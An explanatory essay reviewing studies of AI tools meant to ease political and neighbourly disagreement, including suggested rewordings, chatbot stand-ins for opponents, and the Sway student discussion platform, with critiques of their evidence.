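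Clustering fell by an average of 0.135 over the four rounds with relational assistance, but stayed level or rose slightly without AI. Individual assistance had no clear effect on clustering, but it made the groups' opinions move apart faster. The average distance between them grew by about 0.29 points per round on a 7-point scale, compared with about 0.11 without AI.

Only 6.4 per cent of participants changed their stated stance at any point. About a third switched groups after each round, with or without AI, but with relational assistance their moves left the groups less sorted by opinion. A separate measure also suggested that opinions within each group were more varied with relational assistance, although that result was not statistically conclusive.

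In May 2026 the researchers tested whether people could do this without AI. They showed 154 new participants a permanent on-screen reminder to acknowledge others' points, find common ground and use a cooperative tone. The reminder had no detectable effect on clustering. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the new participants took part about nine months later and were not randomly assigned alongside the others. The result does fit earlier research, cited by Huq and colleagues, in which people struggled to write receptively even when they meant to.

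Claggett, Kraut and Shirado (2025), in *Relational AI*, found a similar contrast in how people behaved after a conversation. They had 482 people chat with someone who either shared their views or didn't, and then play a game that measured trust through cooperation. Suggestions fitted to the user's own views and style widened the gap in cooperation between like-minded partners and opponents. Relational suggestions raised cooperation with opponents to the same level as with like-minded partners. Claggett and Shirado worked on both experiments, so a test by a different team would add more evidence than a third experiment by the same team.

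A tool that helps Anna make her case more forcefully could drive the neighbours further apart, even if she likes every sentence. But people can stay in a mixed group, or cooperate with an opponent, without understanding the other side. They may stay because the conversation is pleasant.

### Most suggestions went out unedited

Participants in the group experiment sent 96.3 per cent of the suggestions they used without changing a word. The model wrote 45 per cent of all messages under individual assistance and 37 per cent under relational assistance. About a quarter of participants under relational assistance never used a suggestion, compared with 18 per cent under individual assistance. The heaviest users of suggestions also tended to post the most, so a minority could set the tone for a whole group. In some groups, the same model may have written much of the conversation.

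Participants also posted up to 38 per cent more messages with individual assistance than without AI, and up to 20 per cent more with relational assistance, although they wrote fewer messages themselves. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) describes earlier evidence of the same trade-off, in which AI tools bring more people into a discussion but may lower its quality. In the group experiment, even the messages that people wrote themselves were slightly more positive with relational assistance than in chats without AI.

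Participants may have sent so many suggestions unedited because they were good, or because three minutes left little time for editing. Either way, the lack of editing weakens the main safeguard in these designs, which is that people check the words before sending them. Participants had a lot to check in this experiment because the model's instructions called for a new contribution every two or three turns and suggested telling a story, such as "I remember learning evolution in school and feeling conflicted". The model had the participant's stance and chat messages but no information about their schooling, so it would have to invent any such memory that the participant hadn't already mentioned.

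The suggestions may rarely have included invented memories. Messages in the AI-assisted chats scored lower for personal stories on an automatic rating than messages in the chats without AI. But even one invented memory can do harm. If a suggestion falsely said that Ben drove his mother to the clinic every week, and he sent it without checking, Anna might feel warmer towards him but know less about him than before.

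### What later studies add

Nobody appears to have repeated the gun-policy experiment directly, although language models have improved enormously since 2022. Other studies test parts of the idea.

Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen studied whether a better-phrased message gets a better reply. King's College London's *The key to better online debate* reports that more than 3,000 people in the UK and the US wrote a post about a political issue that mattered to them and then saw an AI-written counterargument. The researchers varied its tone, type of justification, political affiliation and willingness to compromise. A respectful tone and willingness to compromise could double the likelihood of a reply that gave reasons and avoided toxic language and partisan attacks. The University of Copenhagen (2025) adds that a better tone does not necessarily change people's attitudes, which is consistent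 with the gun-policy result.

A rewording tool can make a message more respectful, but adding a willingness to compromise changes the writer's position. If Ben isn't willing to compromise, a suggestion that makes him sound willing may get him a better reply by misleading Anna. People can show respect without conceding. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes receptive speakers as people who show that they have considered and understood another view while keeping their own. If Ben does intend to vote no, "I see why you want the kids to play outside, but I'd still vote no" fits that description.

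A message can also lose force when a model makes it more polite. In *Enhancing Citizen-Government Communication with AI* (2025), civil servants found citizens' messages clearer, more polite and more respectful after a model had reworded them. Some reworded requests and enquiries seemed slightly less urgent, though the effects on urgency were mixed and mostly not statistically significant. The civil servants also thought several types of reworded message needed less empathy in the reply. If Ben's mother has to be at the clinic twice a week, Anna needs to know how much this worries him, and a more polite wording could hide it.

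*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) lists problems a platform would face if it suggested kinder wording before people post. Frequent prompts annoy users, software misreads tone and context, and people may not want a platform to read their drafts. Ideas of civility also differ between cultures, so a model could correct bluntness that neither the writer nor the reader would mind. The paper's proposed remedies include letting users switch off particular prompts and running the model on the user's own device. In its sketch of the feature, users can accept a suggestion with one tap, which is convenient but would probably encourage people to send text they have barely read. Sway, an AI guide for students who disagree, also suggests rewordings, but as part of a longer guided conversation.

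### Reactions to AI-written courtesy

Argyle and colleagues do not describe telling partners which messages GPT-3 had helped to write. The partners may have felt understood because they assumed the other person had chosen the words without help.

Several studies suggest that they would have reacted less warmly if they had known. Yin, Jia and Wakslak, in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), found that AI could provide emotional support well but that people devalued its responses. Recipients felt less heard once they learned that a message came from AI, according to the University of Southern California, where the three work. AI wrote those messages, whereas Ben would at least have approved the words. But *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) summarises research in which people also trusted a sender less after learning that AI had been involved, because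 they took its use as a sign of low effort and insincerity.

People can react this way even when the text stays the same. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), people read stories about a civic issue, and researchers then told some of them that AI had generated the stories. One reader responded, "I no longer value what I read". Others felt uneasy but still considered the stories useful and true to real concerns. Readers who learned that AI had not generated their stories often trusted them more.

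All the participants interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) had used AI for advice on communicating with other people. A few thought it insincere when others did so, and one called it "a perfunctory act", but most saw it as a sign that the other person was making an effort. One woman nearly cried when she found out that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her, because it showed how hard her mother was trying to get closer.

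Effort may explain much of the difference. The mother took time to ask for advice about her daughter, whereas someone who taps a ready-made sentence spends almost none. Anna might be touched to learn that Ben had worked with a model for ten minutes to explain his worry about the clinic. But if she learned that he had accepted the first suggestion on the screen, she might reasonably think he wanted to get rid of her.

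Courteous phrases also become weaker evidence of willingness to listen when a tool makes them easy to send. Suppose that 60 of Anna's 100 neighbours are willing to listen to her and 40 are not. Without AI, 45 of the willing neighbours and 5 of the others write "I see your point", so 90 per cent of those who write it (45 of 50) are willing to listen. If a tool offers the phrase to everyone, and 54 of the willing neighbours and 30 of the others send it, that share falls to 64 per cent (54 of 84). This is barely more than the 60 per cent Anna could have assumed without reading any messages. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever a tool spreads a courteous phrase mainly among people who don't mean it. Anna also has less reason to trust neighbours who wrote the phrase themselves, because she can't tell their messages from the others.

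*Trust in times of AI*, by Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues, found a similar loss of trust in an experiment where money was at stake. In its trust game, one player decides whether to rely on another who could profit by letting them down. In one version, players could write their own message or use a promise generated by ChatGPT. AI-generated promises became more frequent but earned less trust. The distrust was partly misplaced, because trustworthy behaviour increased most in the version with AI. Players who sent no message were also trusted less. People who decline a rewording tool could lose trust in a similar way. If everyone in the neighbours' group knows that Ben could have got a friendlier wording with one tap, his bare "fine" may look even more like a deliberate snub.

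Labelling reworded messages would be more honest, but it might cancel the 4-point gain in conversation quality. Researchers could test this by repeating the gun-policy experiment and telling a random half of the partners that a model had suggested some of the wording.

People may also send suggested wording without feeling that it is theirs. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* cites research by Draxler and colleagues in which people felt little ownership of AI-generated text but still declared themselves its authors. Ben might send "I'm open to closing the street" because it sounds reasonable, and then Anna might hold him to it. (In other experiments, slanted writing assistants have shifted their users' opinions.) A tool could reduce this risk by asking him a question before it offers any wording, such as "Would you support the closure if your mother could still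 get to the clinic?" Answering would take him longer than tapping a suggestion, but it would give Anna information that only he could supply.

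## Correcting false assumptions about the other side

Clearer wording won't help Ben much if Anna has already decided what sort of person he is. When she remarked on his parking space, she was treating him as a type of neighbour, the driver who objects to everything. Some researchers therefore try to correct what people believe about their opponents before the two sides talk. A model could also explain or rewrite a hostile message for the person who receives it.

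### How wrong people are about their opponents

Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans six questions about environmentally friendly consumption, with answers from 1 to 5. Participants answered for themselves and then estimated how a typical member of the other party would answer. Republicans averaged 3.7, which is mildly favourable, but Democrats thought the typical Republican opposed green products. Democrats' estimates were off by about 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), while Republicans' estimates of Democrats were off by only 0.24.

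People also greatly overestimate the other side's support for political violence. *Democrats overestimate Republicans' support for political violence more than vice versa* describes a survey in which Democrats estimated that 29.6 per cent of Republicans supported political violence, while 1.8 per cent of Republicans said they did. Republicans estimated that 19.5 per cent of Democrats supported it, while 3.5 per cent of Democrats said they did. Some supporters of violence may not admit it in a survey, but a great many would have to be lying to explain gaps this large.

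Many people also feel more disliked than they are. In *Why partisans feel hated*, Lees, Cikara and Druckman (2024) used surveys from the 2020 US election and found that most partisans overestimated how much the other party disliked them. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) found similar pessimism about strangers online in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*. People thought that 43 per cent of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments, when about 3 per cent had.

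There is little good evidence that correcting people's false beliefs about the other side calms them down. *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective* (2024) pools 67 statistical tests from 12 earlier studies and finds only weak evidence that such corrections work. Its own experiments, with 2,846 people, changed what Americans believed about the other party's members, policy views and support for undemocratic practices. These corrections did not consistently reduce partisan animosity, but they did make people's understanding of the other party more accurate.

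### A chatbot that stands in for the other side

People might learn more by talking to their opponents than by reading statistics about them, but they avoid such conversations. To measure how strongly, Lira Luttges and colleagues had 608 people choose repeatedly between a three-minute conversation about immigration with someone from the other party and a period spent reflecting on their own death. Participants had to go through with their final choice. On average, they found the conversation with a human opponent about as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death. When an AI played the opponent, the figure fell to 5.1 minutes.

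The 500 people who had answered the environmental questions then spent ten minutes talking with a chatbot instructed to answer as a typical member of the other party. Afterwards, their estimates of the other party's views were 0.39 points more accurate on the 5-point scale, and their warmth towards it rose by 4.3 points out of 100. Unlike the studies of suggested rewordings, this one checked people's beliefs about the other side against what the other side had said. But it had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice.

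The chatbots exaggerated the difference between the parties. On the environmental questions, the Republican chatbot scored 3.1, against 3.7 for real Republicans, and the Democratic one scored 4.6, against 4.1 for real Democrats. Such a chatbot can still help someone whose own guess is worse, but it may mislead someone who already knows the other side well. Suppose one Democrat guesses that Republicans average 2.3 and another guesses 3.6. If both adopt the chatbot's 3.1, the first one's error shrinks from 1.4 to 0.6, while the second one's grows from 0.1 to 0.6. In the study, Democrats started with larger misperceptions and gained far more accuracy than Republicans did.

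The effect on warmth has firmer support. In a further experiment, 679 Democrats either talked to the Republican chatbot, debated cats and dogs with another chatbot, or played Space Invaders. Those who had met the stand-in rated Republicans at 29 out of 100, compared with 17 in both other groups. The effect was short-lived. When Lira Luttges and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,104 Democrats, a gain of nearly 10 points shrank within a week to about 1 point, too little to tell from zero. (Pooling both experiments left a small effect after a week, mostly among the more extreme half.)

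A five-minute chat also made people slightly more willing to talk to a real opponent. Of the participants who had talked to a stand-in about immigration, 67 per cent chose to talk with a member of the other party rather than reflect on death, compared with 61 per cent of those who had discussed cats and dogs. These figures don't measure how well the conversations went.

These results are surprising because the conversations were about the disagreement itself. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* (Santoro and Broockman, 2022), human opponents who described their perfect day to each other grew less hostile, but those who debated their differences did not. Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest that people can take in an AI's arguments because it is not judging them. They also had a model rate the conversations, and the stand-ins differed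 from the cats-and-dogs chatbot mainly in saying things that contradicted party stereotypes. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because a chatbot discussing pets has little opportunity to contradict party stereotypes. A chatbot's manner probably matters as well. In two experiments with 1,035 Americans, Hruschka and Appel (2026) found that a chatbot softened people's feelings towards human opponents more when it listened actively.

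For Anna, the main limitation is that a stand-in represents a group rather than Ben. A chatbot playing "a resident with doubts about the closure" might teach her that many such residents don't care about parking, but it couldn't tell her that Ben's mother has trouble walking or that Ben would accept the closure.

### Opponents who break expectations

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested whether conversations reduce hostility by violating people's expectations of the other party. A Democrat learns little when a Republican disagrees with her, because she expected it, but if the Republican agrees, she has to think about the person rather than the party. This is hard to arrange with human partners, whose opinions usually match their party, whereas a chatbot can be given any combination of party and opinion.

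In September 2025, 1,983 American partisans each chose a political issue and wrote down their position. They then had up to four exchanges with one of four chatbots, which researchers presented as supporting the participant's own party or the other one, and as agreeing or disagreeing with the participant. The main measure was the gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and towards the other, which averaged 47.5 points beforehand. The table compares the other three chatbots with the one presented as agreeing and from the participant's own party.

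| Chatbot | Change in the warmth gap | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 points | Cooler feelings towards own party |
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 points | Warmer feelings towards other party |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 points | Warmer feelings towards other party |

The effect in the last row seems to contradict the theory, because people expect an opponent to disagree, but it disappeared when Kim and colleagues counted only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance. Taken together, the two surprising chatbots narrowed the gap by 2.7 points more than the two predictable ones. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it supports the theory but doesn't confirm it.

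In the first row, people who met a disagreeing member of their own party mostly came to like their own party less. That narrows the gap and so reduces measured polarization, but they may not have understood their opponents any better.

At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered the questions again in what looked like an unrelated survey. The only difference that remained was that people who had met a fellow partisan who disagreed with them still saw their own party as further from them on the issue. Participants also found the surprising conversations less satisfying, which may make them less willing to have more.

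Kim and colleagues used the chatbot to isolate a mechanism and did not offer it as a remedy, for which it would have a serious flaw. After talking to an opponent who agreed with them, people placed the other party about 11 points closer to their own position, but the researchers had assigned that agreement regardless of what the party's members think. The new belief would be more accurate on some issues and a new mistake on others. Learning something surprising about an opponent corrects a false belief only if what is learned is true. What Anna would learn about Ben is true, since he raises the sort of objection she expects from an opponent but is open to closing the street.

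### Arguing your own side against an AI

Teachers often have students argue against their own opinion, hoping to open their minds. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) expected the same exercise to work with an AI but found the opposite in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*. Of their 527 American participants, 469 argued with a chatbot, either for or against their own view, and 58 wrote an essay alone.

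People who defended their own view softened more towards those who disagreed with them than the devil's advocates did, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Their opinions also moved further towards the other side, so some of the softening may have been persuasion. They probably changed more because they heard opposing arguments, while the devil's advocates faced an eloquent chatbot that defended what they already believed. The devil's advocates also reported less understanding of the other side's perspective than people who had made the same case in an essay, though the essay group was too small for a firm comparison.

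The benefits were narrow. Participants who softened on the issue they had discussed did not shift on three other issues. When they returned two weeks later for a session on a new topic, their feelings towards opponents had hardened again. But these were opponents on the new topic, so the softening may have worn off or may never have extended beyond the first. Either way, arguing with a chatbot about the street closure would probably not prepare Anna for a later dispute about bins.

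The devil's advocates did show one delayed gain, a slight rise between the sessions in their general tendency to take other people's perspectives. Zhu and colleagues treat this as an idea to test, because it came from an unplanned analysis and a third of the participants did not return.

### Preparing for a discussion with real people

In studies so far, the chatbot has mostly replaced the human opponent. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 people talk first to a chatbot and then to a research assistant, who followed a script and disagreed with them. The topic was whether economic growth helps the environment. After talking to a chatbot that opposed everything they said, 59 per cent of participants changed their stated position, compared with 31 per cent after a balanced one. But those who had faced the opposing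 chatbot expressed agreement with the human in 31 per cent of the analysed exchanges, compared with 49 per cent for those whose chatbot had always agreed with them. A chatbot that always agrees with Anna might therefore make her more agreeable to Ben without changing her assumptions about him.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with real discussions, reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. They put 1,173 Americans into three-person text chats about a policy, and people disagreed about the policy in about three-quarters of the groups. Before the chats, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral. It asked what they thought, which parts of it they knew or only assumed, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and a third set watched an unrelated video.

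A model then scored the discussions for qualities such as giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and seeking consensus. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups, so about 62 per cent of them did better than the typical video group. The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed. Writing alone did not improve the discussions and left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did.

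The chatbot also led people to report that they understood the other side's reasons slightly better. After everyone had taken part in the discussion, that advantage was no longer clear, perhaps because the others had by then heard those reasons from actual opponents. Li and colleagues did not check this self-reported understanding against what the opponents in each group thought, and the couples studied by Eyal and colleagues became less accurate when they only imagined their partner's perspective. A chatbot with no information from Ben can help Anna notice that she is guessing about him, but it can't tell her what he thinks.

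People may also avoid opposing views even in a tool built to show them. In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tracked the eyes of 40 people as they explored topics such as abortion and universal basic income in two systems. In one, AI characters with different views debated each other. The other was a search tool that listed arguments for and against side by side. Participants spent 52 per cent of their reading time on opposing arguments in the debates and 54 per cent in the search tool, after adjustment for the number of characters on each side. The difference was not statistically reliable.

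Users could choose the characters, and on average they picked about one more ally than opponent. The plain list gave users no such choice. The reading figures leave out sessions in which people looked at only one side, so they may make the debates look better than they were. If Anna could choose who explained Ben's objection to her, she might well choose someone who shares her opinion of him.

### Rewriting a hostile thread for its readers

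A tool could restate the quarrel itself for someone reading it. *Politeness Man* (Chua, 2026) describes "The Politer", which the journalist Gina Chua built over a lunch break. It takes a social media thread, discards the insults, looks for the underlying arguments, builds the best version of each and combines them in a neutral report. Chua tried it on a thread of some 500 comments about transgender players in women's basketball and got a report of about 500 words. She found the arguments weak but was glad to learn what they were without reading the abuse.

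The Politer is a prototype that took about an hour to make, and Chua expects it to break under serious testing. Her post is one person's impression of one thread. None of the experiments above gave a reader an annotated or rewritten version of a hostile message while its writer was still in the conversation, so they don't test this kind of tool either.

The difference matters because Chua was an outsider who wanted to know what each camp thought, while Anna has to answer Ben. If the tool turned Ben's question about the clinic into the best general case against the closure, including an argument about deliveries, Anna would rebut points he never made. He would then have to write "I never mentioned deliveries", having already written "I never mentioned parking".

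For someone in Anna's position, a note under the original message is probably safer than a replacement. The note under Ben's first reply could read, "'Fine' may be sincere or sarcastic. He has not said that he opposes the closure." This corrects her assumption without stating what he meant, and it gives her an obvious question to ask him.

### When the hostility is real

Since people tend to overestimate their opponents' hostility, a charitable reading will often be more accurate than a hostile one. But some messages are contemptuous or threatening, and a tool that rewrites them as reasonable points misinforms the reader. Only the first message in this table comes from the original exchange. The others show how it might have continued.

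| Ben writes | An overly charitable version | What Anna would miss |
|---|---|---|
| "I never mentioned parking. Typical." | "Ben would like to clarify that parking is not his concern." | He is angry, and her accusation is the reason. |
| "People like you shouldn't get a say in anything." | "Ben would like more residents to be involved in the decision." | He is expressing contempt for her. |
| "Close it, and see what happens to your kids' bikes." | "Ben is worried about the safety of bicycles on the street." | He may be threatening to damage them. |

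Even the mild first case does some harm. "Typical" is rude, but it is the only sign that Anna has offended Ben, and without it she has less reason to apologise. In the third case, she might leave the bikes outside and tell nobody, or she might reply, "Good point about the bikes!", which Ben would take as mockery because he knows what he wrote.

Accurate beliefs about a group do not prevent this error. Suppose that only 20 of 1,000 neighbours would damage someone's property. Ten of those 20 write the sentence about the bikes, and so do ten of the other 980, as a bad joke. Assuming that a neighbour would not damage property is right for 98 per cent of the neighbours, but wrong for half of those who wrote the sentence. A tool therefore has to weigh the message itself as well as what people like its writer usually mean.

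In a mostly calm group, a tool that treated every message as harmless would be right nearly all the time and would miss every threat, so a tester should count missed threats separately from harmless remarks that the tool treats as hostile. If the tool leaves a harmless joke looking harsh, Anna can ask Ben what he meant, but if it hides a threat, she doesn't know there is anything to ask about. It would be safer for the tool to leave the sentence about the bikes exactly as Ben wrote it and add a note that it may be a threat.

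## Sway: an AI guide in one-to-one student disagreements

Sway is a free chat platform for students in which a language model called Guide moderates a conversation between two people who disagree. Simon Cullen and Nicholas DiBella, philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, built it to reproduce the discussions in Cullen's course on controversial ideas, where trained assistants moderated conversations about topics such as abortion and gun rights. More than 11,000 students at over 100 institutions have used the platform, according to *Sway*, a fact sheet from Heterodox Academy, which promotes open inquiry at universities and supports the project.

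### From survey to quiz

An instructor chooses the topics, and students mark how strongly they agree or disagree with a statement on each. Sway then pairs students who disagree. Cullen and DiBella write in *Philosophers Develop AI-Based Teaching Tool to Promote Constructive Disagreement* that when no such pairs are left, two students who have no idea what to think explore the topic together. If two students agree, Sway randomly picks one to play devil's advocate with Guide's help.

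The pair then chat in writing, either in one sitting of about half an hour or in bursts over several days. Instructors cannot read the chats. In *Equip Students to Dialogue Across Differences Using an AI Guide* (2025), a Teaching in Higher Ed interview with both developers, DiBella compares the slower chats to correspondence chess because students have time to calm down before they reply.

Guide follows the whole chat and joins in unprompted. It asks students to clarify vague arguments, points out assumptions and contradictions, and supplies facts. In the neighbours' thread, it could have asked Ben whether he would accept the closure if his mother could still get to the clinic, before Anna could guess.

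Sway also checks each message before delivering it. If the wording seems unconstructive, it suggests a more respectful version, which the student can accept, replace with another suggestion or dismiss. If the student dismisses it, Guide steps in to steer the pair back to the issue and becomes firmer if they don't cooperate. DiBella said in the interview that students could still send the original message, even if it was a personal attack. But Dreger (2025) writes in *This game-changing AI tool helps students learn constructive disagreement* that Sway blocks slurs, mere insults and personal attacks.

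### A quiz on the partner's arguments

After the chat, each student takes an automatically generated quiz on what the other thinks and why. Few tools of this kind check whether people understand each other accurately. The quiz has five questions, according to Field (2025), in *Columbia tries using AI to cool off student tensions*, and instructors see the scores. Field also counts survey questions, such as whether students changed their minds, as part of the quiz, but DiBella describes those as separate.

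Cullen and DiBella do not appear to have published any quiz scores. The fact sheet reports how students' opinions changed and how comfortable they felt, but not how well they understood each other. The public evidence on understanding comes from students' own impressions. *The Disagreement Lab* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) quotes Cullen as saying that close to half of participants were surprised by the quality of the other side's reasons. AVDF, a foundation that funds Sway, reports in *Faculty Use AI to Strengthen Civil Discourse in Higher Education* (2026) that early participants agreed more with the statement "I can understand people who disagree with me". Such impressions can be wrong, as they were for the couples Eyal and colleagues studied.

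Published scores would still need a baseline. Suppose Anna's quiz asks for Ben's main concern and offers parking, deliveries, his mother's trips to the clinic and the cost. A random guess is right a quarter of the time. If Ben's concerns were more typical, she could do better by choosing the most common objection, without reading his messages. To measure what Anna learned from the chat, researchers could give the same quiz to students who know only Ben's survey answer. If they average two correct answers out of five and students in Anna's position average four, the chat probably accounts for the other two.

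The answer key could also be wrong. If the model has misread Ben, Anna could lose a mark for understanding him correctly. Cullen and DiBella do not describe asking Ben to check the key, though this would be easy because he is taking his own quiz at the same time.

### Why extreme answers can fade on their own

The Heterodox Academy fact sheet gives the developers' figures on how students' opinions changed. They draw on more than 10,000 pairs of answers, given before and after a chat, on 1,630 topics. The fact sheet mentions no control group. The share of students with extreme positions fell by 23 per cent after a single 30-minute conversation. Of those who started at an extreme, 56 per cent ended with a more moderate view, and 51.5 per cent did so on polarizing topics such as abortion and immigration. Students were nearly five times more likely to moderate an extreme view than to harden a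 moderate one.

If 56 of every 100 students who began at an extreme moved inwards, but the total at the extremes fell by only 23, about 33 others must have moved out to an extreme. Some of the movement both ways is probably noise, because people answer "agree" one day and "strongly agree" another without changing their minds.

Noise of this kind produces regression to the mean. People who give an extreme answer have often answered a little more strongly than they usually would, so their next answer tends to be milder. Suppose that 1,000 students never change their opinions. On any given day, 100 of them have an 80 per cent chance of answering "strongly agree", 400 have a 20 per cent chance, and the other 500 never give that answer. On average, 160 students choose "strongly agree" in the first survey, 80 from each of the first two groups. In the second survey, 64 of the 80 from the first group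 and 16 of the 80 from the second choose it again. The other 80 students, half of those who began at the extreme, appear to have moderated.

Another 80 students move to "strongly agree", so the total stays at 160. Noise alone can therefore explain why so many individual students give less extreme answers, but not why the overall share of extreme answers falls. However, Sway uses the first answers to find people who disagree, so students with extreme answers may be more likely to discuss that topic. The last column of the table shows the result if all 160 of them discuss it but only half of the other 840 do.

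| | All 1,000 students | The 580 who discuss the topic |
|---|---|---|
| "Strongly agree" in the first survey | 160 | 160 |
| Move to a milder answer | 80 | 80 |
| Move to "strongly agree" | 80 | 40 |
| "Strongly agree" in the second survey | 160 | 120 |
| Change | none | −25% |

Students in the last column are also about five times more likely to moderate than to harden, although nobody has changed their mind. Sway's published figures could therefore look much the same even if it had no effect. The example doesn't show that it has none, because the numbers are invented to resemble Sway's and real students may answer more consistently. Heterodox Academy's *How HxA Members Are Teaching Constructive Disagreement with Sway* reports that students' opinions move about 1.5 points closer together on a 7-point scale, but the same doubt applies to this figure. Sway pairs students because their first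 answers are far apart, so some of that gap would close even if the conversation had no effect.

A fair test would give everyone both surveys and randomly assign half to chat only after the second one. A third group could chat without Guide, to separate its effect from that of simply talking to an opponent. In earlier studies by Cullen and DiBella, people discussed topics such as abortion policy and the 2020 US election across party lines. Cullen and DiBella say these studies gave "strong initial evidence" for AI-guided discussion, but their account includes no results from a comparison group. AVDF says a large study will examine students' openness to opposing views and their understanding of competing arguments.

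Controlled evidence supports questioning similar to Guide's. *Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments with 5,000 participants on a different platform, in which an AI prompted people to give supporting arguments. On a gun policy related to mental health, this moderated extreme positions more than reflective writing or AI help with grammar did. In the second experiment, which also covered abortion and voter identification, people with extreme views moderated them and gave more to causes across the party divide. So some of the moderation in Sway may well be real, though these experiments can't show how much.

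### Whether moderation counts as success

Cullen told Teaching in Higher Ed that he doesn't care whether a student moves from pro-choice to pro-life or the reverse, only whether they end up holding their view more rationally. DiBella wrote in a comment under the developers' post that consensus was "not at all our aim". But the fact sheet prominently features the fall in extreme positions, and DiBella told Field that students were "becoming more malleable", which was why the developers had chosen the name Sway.

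These statements are partly compatible. A student who has never heard a good argument for the other side may be too sure of their own view, so it makes sense for them to become less sure after hearing one. But students may also moderate their views because their partner was pleasant, or because a milder answer seems appropriate after an exercise in open-mindedness.

Strong opinions are sometimes correct. The developers' early studies included the claim that the 2020 US election was stolen, and Field asks whether it is productive for two sides to move closer when one of them is wrong. DiBella acknowledged that students might change their minds "in the direction of falsity". A student who moves from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" on the stolen-election claim would count towards Sway's moderation figure, while one who comes to understand why their partner believes it but still strongly disagrees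 would not.

Moderation is therefore a side effect, which may be good or bad, of a tool meant to produce understanding, and the quiz is the better measure of success. The quiz could also help explain why students moderate their views. If they do so because they have understood their partner, then among students who started from the same position, those with high quiz scores should moderate more than those with low scores. If both groups moderate equally, noise or politeness becomes a more likely explanation. DiBella told Teaching in Higher Ed that the developers can link quiz scores to survey answers for students who consent.

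### Whether Guide favours one side

General tests of political slant use prompts written by researchers, whereas Guide has to respond to whatever two students say. Cullen's practical standard is that an expert from each side reads the transcript and neither thinks Guide favoured the other side. The Heterodox Academy fact sheet describes a larger evaluation in which more than 600 Americans with varied politics rated real transcripts and perceived no lean in either direction, though they did detect a lean when the researchers deliberately introduced one.

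The planted bias makes this the developers' best published evidence. Without it, the raters might have found no bias only because they were careless or because bias is hard to see in a transcript. But raters who notice a blatant bias could still miss a subtle one, so the strength of the planted bias matters. Researchers could plant weaker and weaker biases until raters stopped noticing, to learn how large a bias the raters could have missed. Even then, raters might miss bias in what Guide leaves out. If Guide never asked Ben about his mother, raters reading the transcript would not know what he would have said.

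In a survey of more than 3,500 students who took part in the chats, 87 per cent agreed that Guide treated both sides with equal respect and 3 per cent disagreed. These overall figures could hide a problem for a small group. For example, if 10 students in a class of 100 hold an unpopular view, and the 3 who disagreed are all among them, then 30 per cent of that group felt that Guide did not respect both sides equally. Respect is also only part of fairness, because Guide could be equally polite to both students while asking one of them harder questions.

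Equal treatment is harder to define when the facts favour one side. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU AI Tools, Including a Chatbot for Controversial Topics, Connect Humanities* quotes Cullen as saying that Guide corrects statements that are "blatantly and uncontroversially incorrect". If one student makes more such statements, Guide will correct that student more often and may look biased even when it is working as intended.

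### Whether people should do this work

The developers' post appeared on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, and several readers objected in the comments. One, who signed as Nick, argued that people rather than machines should help students disagree, and that the developers were celebrating the loss of 15 teaching assistants' jobs. Cullen replied that the last time he taught the course with a full team, assistants and graders cost about $40,000 and hundreds of students were still on the waiting list. In his view, the realistic alternatives were a small class or a large one without regular guided discussions. Another reader, Tomas, added that help from AI is better than none, even if people are better at it.

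The argument from cost is convincing for a lecture course with hundreds of students. It is weaker for small classes, such as the 22-student economics course Jones describes in *Professor Dan Stone Encourages Healthy Disagreement at Bowdoin*. But even there, a professor could not sit in on 11 private chats at once, and students may speak more freely without a professor present. Cullen says that Sway often moderates better than he could, but he cites no comparison with trained human moderators.

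Nick also doubted that arguing by text prepares anyone to argue face to face. Cullen answered that students will do much of their work in writing. He also expects the skills to transfer, but has not tested this yet. DiBella added that online conversation is the only practical kind for many disabled people. The objection matters less for Anna and Ben, because their quarrel is in writing.

Noah Gordon questioned whether skill was the main obstacle. He argued that people who can disagree constructively may still avoid doing so, and may still think badly of those who hold the opposite view. He gave the example of philosophers, who are supposed to be good at argument but rarely discuss the Israel-Palestine conflict in their own departments. Cullen said that people stay quiet because they fear for their grades, friendships or careers, which is why Sway offers them privacy. Gordon took this to mean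 that Sway's purpose was to provide a small space for such discussions, a more modest goal than improving online debate. That seems to fit the evidence so far.

Patrick Lin, another commenter, objected that some claims don't deserve a balanced discussion, such as the claim that a certain group of people is subhuman. Cullen replied that instructors choose the topics. That is a good answer for a classroom, but a neighbourhood group has no instructor to rule a topic out.

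Staff at Columbia University's Teachers College were testing Sway in 2025. A source at Columbia told Field that the tool would ignore politics and power and "just be about making people feel better". Quiz results would be better evidence against that criticism than the satisfaction figures, because we would expect the same figures from a tool that only made people feel better.

### Calm chats with a reason to behave

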